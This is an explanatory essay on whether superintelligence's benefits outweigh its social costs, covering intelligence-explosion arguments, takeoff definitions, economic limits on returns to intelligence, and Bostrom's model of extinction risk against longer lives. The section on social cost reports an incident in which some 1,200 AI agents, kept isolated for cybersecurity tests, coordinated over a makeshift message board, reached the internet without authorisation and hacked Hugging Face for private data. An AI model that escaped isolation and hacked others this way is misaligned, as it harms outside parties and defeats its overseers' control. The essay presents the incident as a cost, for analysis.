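# Does the value of superhuman intelligence outweigh its social costs, and does it imply a rapid takeoff?

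## The argument and its six premises

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best people in practically every cognitive field. Some people argue that it would be so valuable that humanity should and will build it, even if doing so seriously harms society. They often add that the final progress toward it would be quick, because AI systems that are good at research would do the research on their own successors. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of this argument in the early 1960s.

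The argument has since become a practical matter, because AI companies now use their own systems for much of their research and development (R&D). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The argument depends on several separate claims about value, social costs, money and speed, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

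### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A system that could do the work of both an accountant and a chemist about as well as they do would be much closer.

Superintelligence lies well above that level. According to Brundage's (2015) review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book of that name, uses the word for a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A system that is superhuman only at mathematics, or only at breaking into computers, is therefore not a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in one of these areas long before it becomes superhuman in general.

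Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. If the first AGI appeared in March and a superintelligence followed in September, takeoff would have lasted six months.

A project's social cost is all the harm it does or risks doing to everyone, including people who had no say in it. Chan and colleagues describe a recent case in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The harm to Hugging Face is part of the social cost of OpenAI's work, whoever pays for it. Harm that may never happen also counts, in proportion to its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million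 people counts as a thousand expected deaths.

The private value of a project is what it is worth to those who run it, and its social value is what it is worth to everyone. Suppose a company's AI system designs a cure for malaria, which the company sells for ten dollars a dose. The private value is the company's profit. The social value includes the extra years of life patients gain, which are worth far more to them than ten dollars. Private value can also exceed social value, as when a company earns a fortune by taking customers from its rivals and leaves the public no better off.

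### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the paper with the basic argument for runaway growth in machine intelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than people and could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

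The argument only implies that the process has to repeat, since a single improved machine is not an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes this repetition explicitly, with each AI system creating a successor that is better than it at intellectual work, including AI research.

Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blog post *Good 1964*, on flyingpenguin, reprints the passage with this condition. Quotations often omit it. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, an online collection on organism.earth, ends the sentence just before the condition. The omission changes the argument considerably, because the harms of a machine that nobody can control might outweigh its value.

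A few years earlier, Good (1962) had dealt with costs more directly in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had, and medicine would make "giant strides every month".

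In the same essay, Good wrote that the elimination of disease would bring overpopulation and that cheap robots would bring unemployment. He thought the machines would have to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had created. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He guessed 1978 for the date and judged that the machine would be "cheap at the price". These few pages already contain most of the later argument: the benefits, the harms, a judgment about which is greater, and the feedback from one machine to the next. Good estimated what the machine would cost to build but did not ask who would pay or how they would earn the money back.

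### What counts as a fast takeoff

People who argue about fast takeoff do not always mean the same thing by the term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay on post-AGI scenarios, measure the time from when AI first comes near the human level to when it far exceeds people in almost all areas. Their alternative endpoint is when AI systems do almost all economically productive work. On this measure, a fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. Bostrom also measures takeoff by the real-world time between human-level and superintelligent AI, according to the online post *Redefining Fast Takeoff*.

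Chan and colleagues instead define an intelligence explosion by the pace of progress, as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. The acceleration is relative to how fast AI would otherwise have improved, and no particular level of ability marks its beginning or end. At ten times today's pace, for instance, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

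The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserving "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is mathematically possible if each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit inside two years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real system. Researchers typically assume that such a model fits for a while and then stops matching reality. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve without reaching infinity at a finite date, so extraordinarily fast growth can still fall outside Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

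They use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or the computing power for training. This is a weaker condition, since progress can keep accelerating without heading for infinity.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose AI research keeps to its present pace, and superintelligence is only eight months of ordinary progress beyond AGI. Takeoff is then fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, but Chan and colleagues would not call this an intelligence explosion, because nothing has accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues set no limit on how long the "finite time" in their definition may be, so a curve that climbs gently for thirty years and only then shoots upwards would satisfy it and could still give a slow takeoff.

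From here on, "takeoff speed" refers to calendar time, as in Cotton-Barratt and Ord. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. "Intelligence explosion" means years of AI progress happening in months or less, as Chan and colleagues define it.

### The premises

Writers rarely state the whole argument from value to speed in one place. More often they defend one or two pieces of it and take the rest for granted. The following list is therefore a reconstruction:

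1. Intelligence well above the human level would bring very large benefits.
2. These benefits exceed the social costs.
3. So the work will go on despite the costs.
4. The prize draws in money and talent, which speed up the work.
5. More intelligent systems speed up the making of still more intelligent ones.
6. The builders can capture enough of the value to pay for the work.

Claims about the benefits (premise 1) usually name particular goods. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing, and say that an intelligence explosion could bring such things forward by years or decades. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, makes a more general claim in *Three Observations*, where he writes that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". This means that if intelligence rises in equal steps, each step multiplies its value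 by a larger factor than the step before. Altman infers that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future, which connects the benefits to investment (premise 4). He also holds that spending more predictably produces a more capable system. Without some link of this kind, large expected benefits could attract a lot of capital without speeding up progress.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2 alone, despite the word "so". Premise 2 is a judgement about everyone's gains and losses, whereas premise 3 is a forecast of what certain people will do. The forecast does follow if, for example, a government weighs the benefits against the social costs and lets the work continue. But a company might continue because its own gains exceed its own losses, while most of the harm falls on other people. The work would then go on even if premise 2 were false.

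Premises 4 and 5 are both about speed, but they describe different sources of it. In premise 4, money and talent come from outside the AI systems, as investors see a chance of large profits and companies buy more computers and hire more researchers. In premise 5, the feedback comes from the systems themselves. As Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at AI R&D, and this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Good's explosion depends on premise 5 alone. Cunningham and colleagues object to his word "unquestionably", because the loop may fail to produce an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds it back.

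Premise 6 is about private value, so it can be false even when the social value is enormous, as with the malaria cure if other firms could copy it freely.

### Three conclusions that can come apart

People use these premises to support three conclusions: that humanity should pursue superintelligence, that takeoff would be fast, and that the efforts to build superintelligence are viable.

The case for pursuing superintelligence rests on the size of its benefits (premise 1) and on the claim that they exceed its social costs (premise 2). Speed and funding matter only to the extent that they change those benefits and costs. The forecast that the work will continue (premise 3) does not support the conclusion that it should, since people also do things they should not.

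A fast takeoff depends mainly on the feedback between AI systems and AI research (premise 5), with help from money and talent (premise 4). It also requires that the work continue. The benefits matter here because people invest in expectation of them. Whether the benefits exceed the social costs doesn't directly affect speed, since a harmful technology can also arrive quickly.

An effort is viable if its builders can pay for it until it succeeds and can then earn enough to justify what they spent. This requires that the benefits be large, that the builders can capture enough of them (premise 6), and that nobody stops the work (premise 3). Investors may cover the losses for years, but they do so because they expect a return.

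Suppose superintelligence arrives after forty years of steady work following the first AGI, and rids the world of most infectious disease. Pursuing it may well have been right, even though takeoff was slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give reasons to think that such a delay would be an advantage. Safety researchers would know much better what kind of system they had to make safe. Concern would spread through society, and the amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Competitors would have time to catch up, so no single system would dominate, although Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether this would be good overall. If they are right about the safety work, a slower takeoff makes superintelligence more worth pursuing.

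Chan and colleagues hold nearly the opposite combination of views. They take seriously the possibility of a near-term intelligence explosion and think one would bring large benefits, but they do not conclude that companies should press ahead. They want governments to gain more visibility into automated AI research and to develop ways to steer and constrain it.

Viability can fail independently of the other two conclusions. In the forty-year case, a company that borrowed heavily because it expected a fast takeoff could go bankrupt within ten years, decades before the technology proved its worth. Even in a fast takeoff, the company might never recover what it had spent if rivals could reproduce its system within weeks and undercut its price, because most of the value would then go to users.

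## Whether intelligence keeps adding value above the human level

Premise 1 holds that intelligence well above the human level would bring very large benefits. This depends on what further intelligence would add after the world's best people have done what they can. The past value of human intelligence does not settle the question, because the benefit of adding more of an input can shrink as its supply grows. A village with no doctor gains much more from its first doctor than from its fiftieth.

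AI could also be valuable without being smarter than human experts. A company might run a million copies of a system that reasons as well as a good chemist, or one copy at a hundred times a chemist's speed. Forecasts of AI's benefits often combine the gains from more copies and faster work with the gains from better reasoning, which makes it hard to tell how much of the expected value comes from intelligence above the human level.

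### Amodei's marginal returns

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the answer, makes a detailed optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doubts both that such AI would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

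To find out what lies between, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. The outside world moves at its own speed, since cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Finally, physics sets absolute limits,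 such as the speed of light.

Most of these limits are looser over decades than over weeks. A very capable system might invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI systems to find ways around many of those limits later.

Amodei's main estimate is for biology, where he guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as fast as now, giving the world 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it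 to edit genes. The same few researchers also tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, often in small projects that nobody thought promising. Amodei infers that ingenuity is scarcer than money or equipment. He is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments can't start until others finish.

CRISPR supports him up to a point, because it is a clear case of a useful idea that went unnoticed for decades. But people remember the ideas that worked, and a list of successes doesn't show how many equally clever ideas failed in the laboratory.

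A commenter in *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei imagines AI systems only a bit smarter than the smartest people and gives no argument that progress would stop there. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks other inputs would limit the effect. If the commenter is right, his estimate could be far too low. The objection also means Amodei's essay is weak evidence about superintelligence, since a very large number of fast, human-level geniuses might achieve most of what he describes.

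### The evidence from hominid brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, looks for evidence in human evolution. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, and a large head makes birth dangerous. Even so, hominid brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Evolution has no foresight, so the benefits of each increase had to outweigh these drawbacks at the time, measured in surviving offspring.

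If the returns on brain size had been falling steeply, brains should have stopped growing early. Yudkowsky reads their long expansion as evidence that the returns were rising. He argues that as the brain's organisation improved, additional tissue became more useful, which justified still larger brains. The practical results also grew much faster than the brains did. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have built cities and developed vaccines.

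The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, uses the same comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI responds to the complaint that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as a kind of superpower by saying that this is a good description of people from a chimpanzee's point of view. It adds that the civilisation of 2017 might seem to have "magic" to people in 1517.

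The second comparison also supports the other side. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference between the two civilisations came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge, better tools and a much larger population. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent vaccines, so some of the gap between people and chimpanzees probably has the same sources.

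Evolution can also favor intelligence without the social value that Premise 1 needs. A larger brain could spread because it helped its owner outwit rivals for food or mates, even if the group as a whole gained nothing. And the fossil record ends at the human level, so while it is good evidence that returns don't fall quickly as brains grow from ape size to human size, it leaves open what happens beyond that.

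### Whether there is one thing to have more of

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), an unsigned draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, challenges the idea that intelligence is a single scale with people partway up. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different cognitive abilities, suited to how each animal lives. More is not always better, because extra abilities can use energy and extra information takes time to sort. On this view, it makes little sense to ask for "more intelligence" without saying which abilities and for what purpose.

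Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the ordinary use of "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". "Strength" is a useful word even though people can be strong in different ways, so that it would be a mistake to insist that Mike Tyson is objectively stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. "Intelligent" is likewise useful when someone calls Einstein more intelligent than a toddler.

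The definition of superintelligence answers part of this objection because it compares AI with people field by field, which doesn't require a single scale. The harder question is whether engineers would get a system that excels in nearly every field or one that excels in only some. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that a system that fails at an obvious task may still have outstanding general intelligence, and that a system that excels at IQ tests may have no broad ability beyond them.

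The Stellenbosch draft also objects that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would solve the problems they mention. Its main example is climate change, which can only be slowed if very many people and organisations stop acting in their own short-term interest. There may be no solution that would work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time.

The draft's low assessment of AI systems has held up less well. It relies largely on 2019–2024 work on their limitations, and it argues that there is no good reason to assume fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity. Systems built on language models have since written and revised software with little supervision and, according to the reports discussed below, settled open problems in mathematics. The draft also counts complex cooperation as a mark of human intelligence, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging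 Face cooperated on a large scale. Other claims have held up better. AI systems' abilities are still uneven, and progress in mathematics does not give anyone a way to persuade a hundred governments to cut emissions.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence itself

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, thinks that additional intelligence has diminishing returns. Mind Matters (2018) reports that his essay against the intelligence explosion claimed that people with an IQ of 170 have no more impact than people with an IQ of 130. His explanation was that, beyond a certain point, circumstances limit what a person can achieve more than ability does. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's claim that civilisation is already a self-improving system and advances at a roughly linear pace. Crivello likes the idea of civilisation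 as an extension of the brain but thinks its growth has already been exponential.

The IQ comparison is weak evidence about superintelligence. Human brains are all similar in design and size, so the difference between an IQ of 130 and an IQ of 170 may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligent machine.

In March 2026 Chollet made a more general argument, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in a column carried by Asia Times. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. An engine that already turns 95 per cent of its fuel into motion has little left to gain, and a mind likewise cannot extract more from its information than the information contains. Chollet thinks smart people are not quite at the bound. Machines would also have faster processing and perfect memory, but he says people can get most of these advantages from external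 tools.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to forecasting. They think many important outcomes have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Suppose that everything anyone could know before an election gives one candidate a 60 per cent chance. A superintelligence could then do no better than a person who forecasts 60 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, though they accept that it has done so at chess, where human limitations matter much more.

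We can conclude little from the existence of a bound until someone shows how close people are to it, and the distance varies by task. Smith suggests this variation is why the mathematician Terence Tao can sound superhuman when discussing mathematics but only sensible when discussing where to have lunch.

Returns can also diminish because researchers use up the easy ideas, so the same effort yields less. On one leading estimate, the productivity of research into computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work. Chips kept improving because companies put in much more money and labour. Greater intelligence could still be useful, but a constant rate of progress may require a growing amount of it.

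Smith accepts that Chollet may be right and still expects AI to raise productivity greatly. First, people can build more data centres at will, which they cannot do with human minds. Second, AI might learn practical knowledge that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors with techniques spread among many employees, each of whom knows different tricks. Sensors and AI could help other manufacturers work out comparable tricks much sooner. Smith's third idea, which is a conjecture, is that nature may contain regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but orderly enough for a computer to exploit, as language seems to be. The first two ideas would make AI valuable even if it never became smarter than people, so they don't support the claim that intelligence above the human level is valuable.

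### Weak links

Even much better thinking may change little if thinking is only part of the work. Economists call the parts that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, someone still has to decide what a computer should calculate. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

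Suppose a carpenter needs five hours to cut the parts for a table and five hours to assemble them, so she makes four tables in a 40-hour week. If a machine cuts the parts instantly and for free, she can spend all 40 hours assembling and make eight tables. Output only doubles, even though half of the work has become infinitely fast. Improving the machine further can't increase output, because each table still takes five hours to assemble. A machine that cut only ten times as fast as she does would already provide most of the gain, letting her make just over seven tables a week.

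The doubling depends on the carpenter moving from cutting to assembly. If one worker only cuts and another only assembles, the machine replaces the first worker and output does not rise.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, extends this reasoning to the whole economy. It allows tasks to replace one another to an extent measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like tabletops and legs. At any value below 1, every task remains essential.

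Suppose that the tasks behind a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

This is because, when σ is below 1, each task contributes a term to the calculation that shrinks as the task's output grows. Infinite output reduces that term to zero, leaving only the share 1 − *s*. The table gives the resulting increase in total output for three cases and three values of σ.

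| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all tasks, by cost | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their baseline and treat the second row as an approximation to automating all cognitive work. They report an 18 per cent gain in output, though the formula gives almost 19. Either gain is remarkably small for unlimited thinking at no cost, but the result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same change more than triples output. Economists can only estimate σ from past price changes, and nobody knows whether those estimates would hold if thinking became a million times cheaper.

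The calculation also keeps the set of automated tasks fixed. In the historical analysis, however, if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in productivity would have disappeared. This suggests that a system superhuman in one field would add much less than one that could take over nearly every field, including physical work through robots.

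In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation spreads and speeds up research, and growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their previous trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulations rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks had been automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Halving the resulting rate of automation almost eliminates the estimated gap between how fast machines and workers have improved across American business.

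Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The disagreement is also partly about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because its author expects automation to happen much earlier. The two sides could agree on how weak links limit growth and still disagree about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

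GDP is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since it would miss most of the social value of a cheap malaria cure. But Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the harms, since damage to one essential link can be enough to break the chain. Someone using AI to hack the financial system would not need it to do everything else.

### What has happened in software and mathematics

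Software is a good place to look for weak links because developers leave records at each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

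Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and releases (packaged versions for users) by 30 per cent. These figures give an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume.

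The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent is slightly unfair, though. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. The comparable increase in commits is therefore 140 per cent, which is still much larger than 30 per cent. A release can also contain anything from one small correction to a year's work, so counting releases may miss some of the improvement.

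Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study covers the tools of 2022 to 2026. Reviewing code and deciding what to build are also cognitive tasks, and better AI might take them over.

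In mathematics, people can delay the work at fewer stages, and the reports from 2026 are more dramatic. Smith writes that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first.

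The obvious way to disprove this is to write down a map that breaks the rule. Anyone with algebra software could then compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, without trusting the AI or its developer. Smith reports that Tao used AI to help understand the solution, which suggests that a leading mathematician took it seriously, but Smith does not say who checked it or how.

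His other examples are harder to assess. He mentions an important question in quantum cryptography without naming it, and he calls the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős almost "child's play" for the best models. Those problems range from fairly easy to extremely hard, so the claim means little without a list of the ones AI has solved and who confirmed the proofs.

If the Jacobian result stands, it is evidence that human mathematicians were some way below Chollet's bound in at least one field. However, the system may have succeeded through speed and persistence, which would make the result weaker evidence for the value of higher intelligence. The social value of the result is also still unclear, because a disproof does not by itself cure disease or lower prices.

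### Where intelligence is the scarce input

Pure mathematics is the clearest case of a field where better reasoning should keep producing results well above the human level. A proof needs no laboratory, and checking one is usually easier than finding it. How much the public gains depends on whether other fields can use the results.

Writing code was once a main constraint in software and is becoming less of one. The scarce inputs now include judgement about what to build, careful review, and users' time and attention. More capable AI could supply the judgement and review, but it could not give people more hours to try new apps.

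In biology, a shortage of intelligence probably limits discovery more than testing. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and researchers need huge trials to detect a small effect. A drug that worked very well could pass much sooner, and he cites the approval of mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If so, better ideas would shorten testing too. But effects that take decades to appear, such as those of drugs against ageing, would still be slow to measure. The case for large benefits in biology is strong, although the tenfold figure is only Amodei's guess.

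Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, because they lack the data. A superintelligence might design a cheaper accelerator, but someone would still have to build and run it. Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems would improve only a little even with better data.

Good economic advice can be worth a great deal to poor countries. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year for long periods in the late twentieth century, which Amodei attributes partly to good decisions by planners. But corrupt officials may ignore good advice, and people may refuse treatments they distrust. Amodei is therefore less confident about growth in poor countries than about new medicines.

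The Stellenbosch draft is right that agreement between governments on climate change is scarce, and nobody has shown that greater intelligence would produce more of it. But technology can reduce how much agreement is needed. Each country has a reason to let the others pay for clean power when it costs more than coal, but countries will buy it for their own benefit if it is cheaper. Amodei expects AI research to lower the cost of clean power, and intelligence would be valuable for that part of the problem. Old power stations would still take years to replace.

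The returns to intelligence are most doubtful where people compete. A better military strategist is extremely valuable to one country, but if its rival has an equally good one, both have paid for a strategist and neither gains an advantage. Amodei expects AI to advance health, but sees no strong reason to expect it to advance peace or democracy in the same way. In war and propaganda, greater intelligence could be enormously valuable to whoever has it while its value to society is zero or negative.

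## Weighing the risk of extinction against longer lives

Premise 2 holds that the benefits of superintelligence exceed its social costs. The worst of these would be human extinction, so the benefits must be large enough to justify some risk of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) proposes longer lives as such a benefit, since a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, saving billions of people who will otherwise die. He calculates that superintelligence could raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it were quite likely to kill them all.

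Bostrom reaches this result from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts the interests of people who may exist later. The choice between these views affects his answer more than any number in the paper.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom disagrees with critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a person who was in no danger risks death for nothing. He argues that everyone is already in danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

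He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds he will gain many years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die first.

However, a patient chooses for himself, and his death leaves the rest of humanity alive. Most objections to Bostrom's paper start from one of these two differences.

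### The go/no-go rule

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose people have a chance *m* of dying each year, whatever their age. Their life expectancy is then 1/*m* years, so a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives them 40 years.

Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ be the death rate and the quality of life without superintelligence, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ the same quantities after a successful launch. Never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀. A launch that has a probability *x* of killing everyone is worth (1 − *x*)·*q*₁/*m*₁, because people get the long life only if they survive. Launching is better when

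(1 − *x*)·*q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀).

Bostrom estimates that people now have 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

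A much smaller benefit still justifies a large risk. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good.

These limits assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to 25 per cent. The other ninety-nine people would take the risk without living any longer. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would share in the benefits.

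The rule also gives a failed launch a value of zero, the same as immediate death. Some failures might be worse, for instance if an AI system or its owners kept people alive in misery. If failure were as bad as success is good, the limit would be 49 per cent.

In a footnote, Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 90 per cent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as a certainty that 90 per cent of people die and the rest get 1,400 years of life. Few people would think the second outcome worthwhile, and the first is even worse for anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

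### How long to wait

The go/no-go rule doesn't include the option of launching later, when researchers may have made AI safer. Bostrom therefore adds a starting risk that falls by a fixed fraction each year. A later launch is safer, but some people die while waiting for it.

His formula for the best delay implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

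where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. After one year it is 18 per cent, so the chance of success has risen from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative increase of 2.5 per cent. But at an annual death rate of 1 in 40, 2.5 per cent of people have died in the meantime, so the two effects almost exactly cancel.

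This leaves out the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. That life is worth very little next to 1,400 years, but here it is enough to favour a delay of 8.1 months. The delay adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years, so in the model waiting is only slightly better than not waiting.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results for other starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
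|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense in the model only when safety progress is neither so fast that a short wait is enough nor so slow that waiting barely reduces the risk. When progress is very slow, an immediate launch can be the best choice even at a 50 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk falls by a relative 1 per cent a year, for example, a year's delay reduces it from 50 to 49.5 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people die during that year.

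The assumed death rate is much too high for short delays, though. If one in 40 of the world's eight billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The two differ because death rates rise with age, so an average of 40 remaining years does not mean that a fortieth of the population dies every year.

In the worked example, reducing the risk from 20 to 18 per cent prevents 160 million expected deaths among eight billion people, far more than the 62 million who die during the year. With the actual death rate, the best delay would be roughly a decade instead of eight months. The go/no-go rule avoids this problem because it depends only on life expectancy.

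### Discounting, quality of life and caution

People often care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, which lowers the value of each later year by a fixed percentage. At his medium rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the go/no-go model from 97 to 44 per cent.

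Discounting also makes delays longer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, the wait is 76 years. Bostrom writes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high", but this understates its effect when safety progress is slow.

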